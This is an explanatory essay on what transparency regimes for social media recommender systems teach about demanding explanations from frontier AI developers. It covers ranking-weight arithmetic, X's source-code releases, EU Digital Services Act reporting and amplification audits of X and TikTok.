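# What platform recommender transparency regimes teach about demanding explanations from AI developers

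## Feeds, frontier models and what counts as an explanation

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all build their main feeds with one, so a handful of companies largely decide what a few billion people read and watch. For about a decade, governments, researchers and auditors have pressed those companies to explain how their feeds work and how they affect politics, public health and children. They have demanded published ranking rules, access to data, risk reports and answers to formal questions, and the explanations they received have varied widely in usefulness. Legislators and regulators now make similar demands of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. How much these officials can learn from the experience with platforms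 depends on how similar the two technologies are and on what counts as an explanation.

### How a feed is made

Each time a user opens the app, software must reduce an enormous number of posts to a short ordered list, and it starts by gathering candidates. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs this step for X from the source code the company released in March 2023. The system collected about 1,500 posts for each request, roughly half from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere. A simple statistical model then removed some of them before the steps that needed more computation.

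A larger neural network then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or otherwise engage with each surviving post. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces nearly all such predictions to the question of how similar users reacted to similar posts. The evidence is mostly past behaviour. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record on more than half a million videos.

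The predictions feed into a score:

score(user, post) = Σ w(a) × P(a | user, post)

The sum runs over the possible actions a. P is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on this post, and w(a) is the weight the company puts on the action. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. Take two posts with invented probabilities: the user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of resharing it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 1%. With a like worth 1 and a reshare worth 30, A scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B goes on top. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Now A scores about 0.10 and B about 0.055, and the order flips, though neither the posts nor the user has changed. (Facebook's real formula also adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting.)

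Sorting by score alone would fill the feed with one or two favourite accounts, so further rules filter and reorder the list. They spread out authors and topics and push down posts that other models have flagged, for instance as probable hate speech.

People choose which actions count, how much each one weighs, and what the filters do, but the probabilities come from training on past behaviour. The learned share has grown over time. Facebook's 2010 formula used no machine learning; engineers decided by hand that photos, for example, should outrank text. In January 2026 X released a rebuilt system whose predictions come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. According to *X For You Feed Algorithm*, published by xAI, the company's engineers adapted the transformer from its own Grok-1. The rebuilt system still uses a weighted sum. *Why Does Misinformation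 Propagate Faster?* reports that when X published new weights in August 2026, a reply counted for 5.0, down from an earlier 13.5.

Nobody can read most of the system behind a modern feed, but a small part of it reads like a policy, which a company can publish and outsiders can dispute.

### How a frontier model is made

Nearly all of a frontier model is unreadable. The developer trains a neural network, typically with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict the next fragment of text in data that includes much of the public internet, books and code. The developer then shapes the model's behaviour by rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer, and solutions that a machine can check, such as code that runs. Staff and sometimes outsiders test the model for dangerous abilities. The developer adds safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers,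 and releases the model through an app or a paid interface, usually with a system card, which is a report on its testing and behaviour. Some developers also write long documents about how the model should behave and train it on them, but the training may not have produced the behaviour they describe.

Nobody can read a model's parameters to find out why it refused one request and granted another, because each parameter contributes to many unrelated answers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what the computations inside a network do, can link some patterns of activity to recognisable concepts and sometimes change a model's behaviour by changing those patterns. They cannot yet fully explain why a large model did a particular thing. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either, because the reasons it gives may not match the computation that produced the answer. Models differ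 from feeds in this respect only by degree. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, a Georgetown Law concept paper by Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, lists real-time ad placement and large language models together as examples of machine decision-making that resists explanation.

### Four meanings of "explanation"

Someone who asks a company to explain its system may want to know how it works, why the company designed it that way, what effects it has, or how the company knows any of this. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

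| Meaning | A question about a feed | A question about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| How the mechanism works | Which predicted actions raise a post's score, and by how much? | Which instructions and filters act on a request before the user sees an answer? |
| Why the company designed it so | Why does a comment count for more than a like? | Why did the developer release the model with this safeguard and not a stricter one? |
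| What effects it has | Do teenagers who linger on dieting videos then get more of them? | Does the model give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon? |
| How the company knows | Which experiment found no harm, and on which users? | Which tests found no dangerous help, and how hard did the testers try to get it? |

Facebook's reshare weight is a good example of how the four differ, because an unusual amount about it is public. The mechanism can be described in a page. The stated reason for the 2018 formula was to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and the media. The effect was partly the opposite of what the company wanted. In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and Narayanan points to the reshare weight as a potential cause. Facebook cut that weight to 1.5 but left the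 weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this fix also went wrong, since divisive posts reliably draw comments, but he adds that nobody outside the company can be sure without more internal documents.

Even complete knowledge of a mechanism would leave its effects uncertain, because they depend on users as well as the ranking. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network while the platform made users less likely to see it. A 10% reduction barely mattered but a 20% reduction cut the post's reach tenfold, which would be hard to predict from the rule alone. In August 2026, the month of X's new weights, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported a Stanford-led study finding that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. A reader might suspect this from a list of weights, but it took a study to find it.

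Companies themselves may not know whether their feeds cause harm. Their standard tool is the A/B test, in which a random group of users gets a changed feed and analysts compare the group with everyone else. The comparison assumes that changing one user's feed does not affect other users. If a feed damages an election, both groups are affected, so the test can show no difference despite the harm. A company can then honestly report that it found no evidence of harm, even though its experiment could not have detected it. This is why the question of how the company knows deserves its own row.

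The four meanings also call for different evidence. Cohen and colleagues argue that a regulator can detect some effects from outside by sending test inputs and checking the outputs. To learn how a harm arises and what the company considered, it needs internal records of experiments and of models the company trained but shelved, as well as messages between teams. Source code can be useful, but it is sometimes a distraction.

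### What makes an explanation usable

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) set out ten limits to transparency, challenging the assumption, common in calls for it, that seeing a system leads to understanding it and then to controlling it. Disclosure does little if nobody has the power to act on it. A company can hide important information among thousands of unimportant pages. Engineers with full access to an image-recognition system have been unable to say where its errors came from, and even complete code and training data show a changing system at only one moment. Ananny and Crawford conclude that looking inside a system is too narrow a demand, and that overseers should study how the software, the company and the users affect one another.

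In *Towards platform observability* (2020), Rieder and Hofmann develop much the same criticism into a programme. They propose "observability", a standing capacity to watch platforms, in place of the hope of opening the black box once. It has three principles: studying a platform's effects on society as well as its algorithm, observing it continuously, and building lasting expertise among regulators, researchers and journalists. The third addresses Kemper and Kolkman's concern in *Transparent to whom?* (2019) that algorithms cannot be held to account without a critical audience.

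Narayanan is more optimistic than Rieder and Hofmann. He thinks recommendation algorithms are simple to understand and that the trouble lies in what companies withhold. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because he agrees that researchers are far from explaining the algorithms' effects, which are Rieder and Hofmann's main concern. He is also right that the general mechanism is simple, since it took only a few paragraphs to describe above. That claim is harder to maintain for frontier models, because so little of their mechanism is in a form anyone can read.

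Evidence on what disclosure achieves comes from older fields. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared eighteen "targeted transparency" policies, which compel organisations to publish specific facts for a specific purpose, such as nutrition labels and company accounts. The policies that worked gave people facts they wanted at a time and in a form that let them act. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes a cycle in which people must notice and understand the information and change their choices, and the discloser must notice that change and respond. If any step fails, the cycle stops. With feeds and frontier models it stops early because few users could judge a ranking formula or a biosecurity test, so a regulator has to notice the information and act on it instead.

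A regulator in that position can use an explanation if it is specific to the service, can be checked against independent evidence, arrives in time, and gives enough information to make a decision.

An explanation has to be specific because general descriptions fit every company. "We show you what people with similar interests enjoyed" is true of almost any feed, and "we test our models for dangerous capabilities" is true of any developer that runs such a test. Unlike the reshare weight of 30, neither sentence would help an official tell a careful company from a careless one.

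Outsiders need to be able to check a company's explanation because the company holds the data and has an interest in the answer. Enron, an American energy trader, hid huge losses until it collapsed in 2001, even though it was subject to the federal rules on company accounts, the oldest and most trusted disclosure system in the country. More subtly, as Rieder and Hofmann observe, platforms refuse researchers the data needed for an independent study and then cite the lack of such studies as a sign that there is no harm.

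The timing of an explanation matters because the systems change. Facebook had replaced its 2018 weights by the time the public learned of them, from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023 and had updated the file by the time Narayanan discussed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. Even a perfect account of an AI model is useful mainly for historical research, and perhaps in court, once the developer has withdrawn the model.

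An explanation can pass all of those tests and still not tell a regulator what to do. The colour-coded terrorism warnings that the US government introduced in 2002 had a similar problem, because millions of people had no idea what to do when the colour changed. A regulator needs a measure and some idea of how much is too much. Brookings' *Transparency is essential for effective social media regulation* gives the example of hate speech, which a platform could report as a share of all posts or as a share of all views. It argues that a regulator must pick the measure and enforce it.

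An official quoted there doubts the whole approach, arguing that the state controls pollution by setting and enforcing emissions limits, not by asking polluters to describe the insides of their filters. The commentary replies that limits on speech raise constitutional problems, and that governments don't yet know which remedies work. The second reply applies fairly well to frontier models, because there is no agreed measure of danger on which to base a limit. But Weil and colleagues warn that without an agreed measure, mandatory disclosure may also be the wrong tool. Their warning seems strongest for labels aimed at shoppers. A regulator who can ask follow-up questions or order a company to run a new experiment can work with messier information.

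The tests also conflict. The most checkable explanation Cohen and colleagues consider is full reproducibility, which means storing the data, code and computing environment so that an agency could rerun the system. Because this is so costly, they reserve it for the highest-stakes systems, such as voting machines and power grids, and for companies that have already cheated a government monitor.

### The Digital Services Act

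Much of the experience with feeds now comes from one law, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. It covers online services used in the EU, including social networks, marketplaces and app stores, and their duties depend on their size and role, according to the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*. The strictest duties, from risk assessment to data access for researchers, apply to very large platforms, which are platforms and search engines the Commission has designated because at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use them each month. The Commission enforces those duties itself, while national authorities supervise smaller services. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a case usually moves from requests for information to an investigation, preliminary findings and a final decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual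 turnover, unless the company settles first by making binding commitments. *Outside the Black Box* argues that the Act combines familiar rules on disclosing algorithms with newer ones closer to Rieder and Hofmann's observability. AI developers answer mainly to other laws, but in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of designated services as a very large search engine.

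## What platforms publish: ranking rules, source code and transparency reports

Publishing information about how its feed works is the simplest way for a company to explain it, since nobody outside has to ask. Most large platforms describe their ranking in plain language, and X has gone further by releasing source code. Laws in Germany and the EU have also made platforms count the posts they remove, but those counts have little to do with ranking.

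### Ranking rules in plain language

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. As *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains, platforms must also state the relative importance of those parameters and make any controls for changing them easy to reach. The duty covers how the system works in general and does not require platforms to tell a user why a particular video appeared.

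Platforms must also give reasons for the relative importance of the parameters, and the law leaves open what counts as a reason. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) reads the word as suggesting that the choice must follow some human logic, not only a correlation that a machine found, but leaves the question to regulators and the EU's Court of Justice. Platforms with modern feeds would find this stricter reading hard to meet. X can explain that it gives a predicted complaint a huge negative weight because complaints are so rare that a small weight would have little effect. It would struggle to justify how much its model relies on an author's paid checkmark, because the model learned this in training and no engineer chose it.

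Meta's public descriptions are among the most detailed. In June 2023 the company published 22 of them, each for one part of Facebook or Instagram, such as the main feed. (Meta calls them system cards, a name AI developers use for a different document.) They list the ranking steps, many of the signals and the user controls, but not the weights. An official could do little with them. For example, the statement that Facebook predicts whether you will reshare a post was true both before and after the company sharply cut the reshare weight.

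*Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) makes the same complaint about Article 27 generally, arguing that a few vague sentences in the terms of service hardly educate or empower anyone. A description can also leave things out. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that X's software contains extra routes for bringing "evergreen" posts into feeds, with no published criteria for what counts as evergreen. They argue that these routes, if active, would plausibly be among the main parameters X has to disclose. The routes are off by default in the code, and outsiders can't tell whether X has turned them on.

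The outside auditors that very large platforms must hire are supposed to check compliance with Article 27. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examined their reports, found that they used different methods. EY, YouTube's auditor, reported that it had changed the settings, compared the recommendations before and after, and found that a user's choices do influence the main parameters. This tests whether changing the settings has any effect, but it doesn't establish that the parameters YouTube lists are the ones that matter most. *Beyond the Checkbox* also criticises the audits for overlooking how users experience the controls.

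Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological feed of followed accounts would qualify. This feed may be more useful than the written descriptions, even though it doesn't explain the main feed, because users and researchers can compare the two feeds.

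### X's source code

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code behind its main feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In his Knight First Amendment Institute analysis, Narayanan thought the most important thing in the release was the ranking formula, which no major platform had published before. Twitter adjusted the formula's weights too often to keep them in the code, so it had to publish them separately.

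Twitter left out the trained models and the data behind them, because releasing either would have violated users' privacy. It also left out most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared people would use the code to evade detection.

Readers still learned from the code that Twitter multiplied the scores of posts from subscribers to Twitter Blue, its paid tier, by two to four. The company's page about the subscription mentioned only a priority for replies. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics used the code to refute a rumour that Twitter was pushing down posts about Ukraine. The center was sceptical about the release as a whole, though, partly because Twitter had just raised the price of the data needed to audit the feed to $500,000 a year.

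X updated the code in September 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer audited that version. Because it has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, ignoring any code that the current feed never calls. They used Anthropic's Claude models to follow references across files and verified the findings themselves. They then sorted the components by how much an outsider could establish about each one.

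| What X released | What a reader can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The logic and its values | What the component does | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| The logic without the live values | What it does, but not how strongly | The discount on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Only a call to an outside service | That some decision happens, and what comes back | The labels that Grok, X's language model, puts on posts |
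| Only a name | Almost nothing | The internal list of "evergreen" posts |

The components that select and order posts fell mostly into the bottom two rows. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 dead ends, places where running code depends on something X didn't release. These included the ranking model and the live values of the 30 ranking weights. The published code sets all 30 weights to 0.0, so the formula as published would give every post a score of zero.

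The 2025 version also made more use of Grok, which can label a post as spam, violent, "low quality" or "slop". The code filters out posts with some of these labels but doesn't define the labels. Another label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics and it doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict that. They did find code, off by default, that can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user receives, but they could not establish whether X uses it or where the counts would go.

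Releasing Grok's instructions and parameters would help only partly. A language model can label the same post differently on a second run, so an auditor who repeats the process may not get the label that X acted on. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors will also need stored outputs. The language model is also the part of a feed that most resembles a frontier model.

Publishing more code can even mislead readers. X left pipelines from 2023 in the repository, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who found them might reasonably conclude that X suppresses its rivals, but the 2025 feed never calls that code. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 such references that would have looked like dead ends if they hadn't first checked which code was reachable.

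X became less open in one respect with its rebuilt system of January 2026, removing the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that such releases create a pretence of transparency because nobody can really use them to audit the system. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, also judged the transformer-based version less transparent than it looks, because a bias that once might have appeared as a readable rule can now be part of the trained model. Musk had promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but xAI published the next major update on 15 May, almost four months later.

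On 13 August 2026 X restored the weights as part of a much larger release. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the published code had grown 10 to 15 times larger and now included the filters. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves. But they can't run the live feed. X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for experiments. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the release, lists the live model's trained parameters, Grok-related prompts and several blanked-out thresholds among the omissions.

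### From weights to a ranking

The August weights are precise enough to use in calculations. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. The weights for negative actions are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

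A hypothetical user follows two accounts. One has posted a recipe and the other an argument about immigration. The table below uses X's weights but invented probabilities, and it leaves out the many other actions that X predicts.

| Predicted action | Weight | Recipe: probability | Recipe: points | Argument: probability | Argument: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 | 3% | 0.015 |
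| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Score | | | 0.158 | | 0.202 |

The argument ranks first, mainly because the model predicts replies. Now suppose a second user is identical except that the model predicts a 0.04% chance that they will report the argument, 0.03 percentage points higher than for the first user. The penalty grows to 0.094, the argument's score drops to 0.131, and the recipe ranks first.

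Some later adjustments are public too, so anyone can work out their effect on a given score. X multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which would lower the argument's score to 0.151, just below the recipe's. It also discounts repeated posts by the same author. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk through the code, the second post keeps 62.5% of its score. That discount alone would lower the argument's score to 0.126 if its author already had a post in the feed.

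Nobody outside X can work out the probabilities, because they come from applying a trained model, whose parameters X hasn't published, to a particular user's private history. X has published the training code, but that isn't enough without the training data, which X has kept private. Narayanan points out that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave much more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm, because the patterns of behaviour that a model uses come from the data.

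Even the right probabilities would give only one user's ranking, and a post's reach also depends on how users respond. Narayanan therefore warned against reading Twitter's multiplier for paying users as a two- to fourfold increase in reach. The true figure could be lower or higher depending on the user and the post, and only Twitter could know it, if it had run an experiment to measure it.

Many readers misunderstood the weights. Within a day, people were dividing 234 by 0.5 and claiming that one report cancels 468 likes. On 14 August, X's engineers added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so the weight has to be large to have any influence. Three days after the note, *X algorithm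 insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) still presented the weights as points per action. A researcher whom Engadget interviewed made a similar mistake, describing the 2023 formula as a tally of real likes and replies, although it too used predictions.

Accounts of Twitter's 2023 weights disagree because Twitter revised them early on. Engadget reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets, whereas the weights in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* make it worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. The August 2026 weights may not have lasted long either, since Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported another change by October.

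### Counting what platforms remove

Governments have put more legal effort into requiring periodic reports on content moderation. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large social networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish figures every six months.

For the first half of 2018, YouTube reported complaints about roughly 215,000 items, Twitter roughly 265,000 and Facebook 1,704. Facebook had counted only complaints sent through a special form for the Act, which was hard to find, and had left out those made through its ordinary reporting button. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for publishing an incomplete report.

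The regulator could act here because the law specified what the company had to count, so an omission was a breach. But it took a year, and the public stood to gain only a better count of complaints, not information about how Facebook chose posts for its feed.

The DSA has since replaced most of the German law and extended reporting to the whole EU. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), the reports must include the number of disputes and suspensions and, for very large platforms, the number of moderators with their qualifications and languages. At first each company used its own format, which made the reports hard to compare. The Commission adopted common templates in November 2024 and required platforms to collect their figures to match them from July 2025, so the first reports in the common format were due in early 2026.

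Platforms must also send the Commission a record of each moderation decision, including what they restricted, on what ground and whether software was involved. The Commission has published these records in the DSA Transparency Database since September 2023, and they now number in the billions. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days and compared them with the companies' transparency reports. The platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, and a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies in X's records.

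*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) examined 156 million records from two months and found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. This figure is hard to interpret because TikTok may be much stricter, face more rule-breaking, or record small actions that X doesn't. X also reported making no automated decisions, which would be surprising for a service of its size. Both studies cover the database's early months, and reporting may have improved since.

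Readers would learn little about ranking even from accurate removal counts, because ranking determines how many people see the posts that stay up. The counts also don't show how much harm the removals prevented. Suppose one platform removes a million posts after ten views each, and another removes 100,000 posts after 10,000 views each. The first reports ten times as many removals, but its users saw the offending posts 10 million times, compared with a billion times on the second.

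The database does cover some ranking decisions, because a platform must file a record when it demotes a post for breaking a rule. But the platform files no record when a post ranks low because the model predicts few replies. Most of what a feed does is based on predictions of this kind, so the database doesn't cover it.

X's August code shows that the platform can limit a post's reach without removing it. Antipov describes safety labels that keep a post out of recommendations to strangers but leave it visible to the author's followers, so the author still gets the usual reactions but stops reaching new readers. X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can download a monthly summary of the labels on their account and posts. An author can learn from the summary that a label may have limited a post's reach, which they usually couldn't learn from the database. The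 summary doesn't show how the feed treats posts without labels.

### Why publication is still worth having

The best argument for publishing ranking rules, code and reports is that it puts a company's claims on record, where others can test them later. Facebook was fined because the complaint figures it had reported were wrong. Trujillo and colleagues could find X's inconsistencies because X had published two accounts of the same activity. Bekavac and Mayer could test the comment about political labels, at least against the rest of the code, because someone at X had written it down.

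Old versions are useful for the same reason. In 2023 Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula apparently ignored how long people paused on a post, because people linger on trashy content they would never share. The August 2026 weights reward time spent. JOPR found a weight of 0.004 per second, so a predicted 125 seconds adds as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. Anyone with both releases can see that X reversed a design choice, and a regulator could ask why.

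In 2023, X's published code raised the scores of paying users. By 2025 those rules had been removed or no longer ran, but the paid checkmark was still an input to the ranking model, and nobody outside X could see its effect. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over the checkmark's deceptive design, but the decision didn't concern ranking. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that someone with legal access could measure this effect by switching the checkmark on and off for matched posts and comparing the model's scores. Without the published code, an official might not have known to ask for that test.

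The usual objection to publishing ranking rules is that spammers and propagandists will use them to game the feed. Narayanan accepts the risk but thinks platforms can detect gaming and design systems that resist it. The objection also looks weaker because X, which withheld its weights on security grounds in January 2026, published them seven months later.

A more serious weakness is that outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Musk seems to recognise this. In July 2026 he promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until someone completes such a check, the most direct evidence of what X's feed does will be what it shows people.

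## Audits that measure what a feed amplifies

Amplification audits compare what people see in a feed with what they would have seen if the feed were arranged differently. Because these audits examine the feed rather than the code, outsiders can run them even when the company publishes nothing. Researchers have used automated accounts, volunteers' browsers, paid participants and, occasionally, the company's help. They have measured several effects, including a shift in users' political opinions, but have rarely been able to explain why the ranking produces them.

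### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets from ranking, as a proportion of what it would get under a stated baseline:

amplification = (exposure under ranking ÷ exposure under the baseline) − 1

If a party's posts reach 300 people in a group with the ranked feed and 200 in an equally large group without it, the amplification is 300 ÷ 200 − 1, or 50%. At 0% the ranking makes no difference, and a negative figure means the ranking reduces the posts' reach. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), a study for Twitter, used this measure, and later auditors have adapted it.

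The formula doesn't say which baseline to use, and the choice can reverse the answer. Suppose that a party's posts make up 12% of a user's ranked feed. Two auditors choose different baselines (all the figures are invented):

| Baseline | Party's share of the baseline feed | Party's share of the ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest posts from accounts the user follows | 8% | 12% | 12 ÷ 8 − 1 = +50% |
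| Recent posts drawn at random, in proportion to their likes | 16% | 12% | 12 ÷ 16 − 1 = −25% |

One auditor reports that the feed boosts the party by half, and the other reports that it suppresses the party by a quarter. Neither is mistaken, because they use different baselines. Using a chronological baseline means assuming that the user's choice of accounts is neutral, so everything that ranking adds counts as amplification. Using a popularity baseline means assuming that other people's likes are neutral, so a feed that ranked posts only by likes would show no amplification.

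Most auditors use the chronological feed as a baseline, partly because some platforms still offer one. But it contains nothing from accounts the user doesn't follow, which supply about half of X's main feed, so the formula divides by zero for those posts. The ranking algorithm also influences the chronological feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that people follow accounts the ranking has shown them, and that authors learn to write what it rewards.

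Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured how much using a ranked feed changes a user's chronological feed. They moved some users of X's chronological feed to the ranked feed for seven weeks. Afterwards, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of users who had not been moved, roughly 24% of posts instead of 15%. An auditor who later compared the two feeds and also found 24% in the ranked feed would report zero amplification, although the ranking had caused the whole increase.

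### Automated accounts

A sock-puppet audit needs the least access, since anyone can open accounts, script their behaviour and record what the feed shows them. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 such accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the US presidential election. Four groups of thirty accounts followed either left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, their right-leaning counterparts, a balanced mix of the two, or nobody. The accounts collected 9.79 million posts without liking or clicking on anything.

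Ye and colleagues wanted to study posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, for which there is no chronological baseline, so they used the balanced accounts instead. They counted how often each author appeared per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top, and adjusted the formula:

amplification = (exposure in partisan feeds + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

Without the 1 added to each count, an author who appeared in left-leaning feeds but never in balanced feeds would have infinite amplification. The adjustment also makes rare authors look less amplified than they are. Doubling from 1 appearance to 2 gives 3 ÷ 2 − 1 = 50%, whereas doubling from 100 to 200 gives 99%.

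Partisan accounts saw more of their own side. Among the authors they saw most, those whom the feed amplified gained an average of 37% more exposure in left-leaning feeds and 30% more in right-leaning ones. Accounts that followed nobody, like a new user's, got right-leaning feeds. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because its only baseline is the assumption that the two sides should get equal exposure. If right-leaning authors posted more that autumn or drew more likes, a popularity baseline could shrink or reverse the gap.

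Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Every week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new TikTok accounts on phones with faked locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first played up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, then spent six days playing whatever TikTok served. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content that agreed with their side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats.

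The team then tried other baselines. The preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes 48 hypothetical feeds that pick videos by likes, shares, comments, followers and similar public metrics, some with a penalty for older videos. None of them leaned as far towards the Republicans as TikTok's did, and most would have favoured the Democrats. TikTok's Republican skew therefore appeared against every baseline, though its size varied, which makes this the most convincing of the sock-puppet results.

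The analysis still covers only what outsiders can count. Watch time was not among the public figures, yet Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok's ranking predicts how long people will watch a video. If viewers of all parties tend to finish videos that attack Democrats, a feed that rewards watch time would lean Republican without anyone intending it. Republican videos did better on four of the public measures, but those four explain under 6% of the gap, so Ibrahim and colleagues think a hidden factor strong enough to account for the gap is unlikely. But those measures may be a poor guide to watch time.

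Only 323 of the audit's 567 runs were usable, and the team could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of those the accounts watched. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, an account of the project, adds that the channels used to train the Republican accounts belonged more often to independent creators, and those used for the Democratic accounts to officeholders. Some of the apparent difference between parties could therefore be a difference between influencers and politicians. However, the same team had earlier found a left-leaning skew on YouTube, so its method doesn't always find a Republican skew.

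The team had planned to continue the audit past the inauguration in January, but it ended early because TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November 2024. A company can stop this kind of audit without knowing that it is under way.

### Real users' feeds

Automated accounts are a few days or weeks old and have no tastes, so auditors need real users to learn what a feed shows people. The simplest way to involve them is data donation, in which users hand over a copy of what a service showed them or recorded about them. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* describes one such collection, in which men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Donald Trump. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project behind the data, said one of the big questions was how much of the gap came from the algorithm and how much from what people wanted. A viewing history records only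 the feed the person had, so it gives auditors no baseline for comparison.

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first ten posts in the ranked feeds of 806 Twitter users. At the same time, they collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked about every post. The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much posts in the chronological feed varied), and more hostility towards the other political party, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other party, by 0.17.

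Companies can answer that they only show users what users want. Milli and colleagues also tested this, by asking users whether they wanted to see posts like each one they were shown. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but among political posts they preferred the chronological ones. The researchers then built a third feed from the posts each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, largely because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so a baseline built from users' stated preferences has its own political slant.

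The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the extension captured the feeds at a single moment. The study would be hard to repeat now. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that the Twitter data interfaces that made many such audits possible no longer exist.

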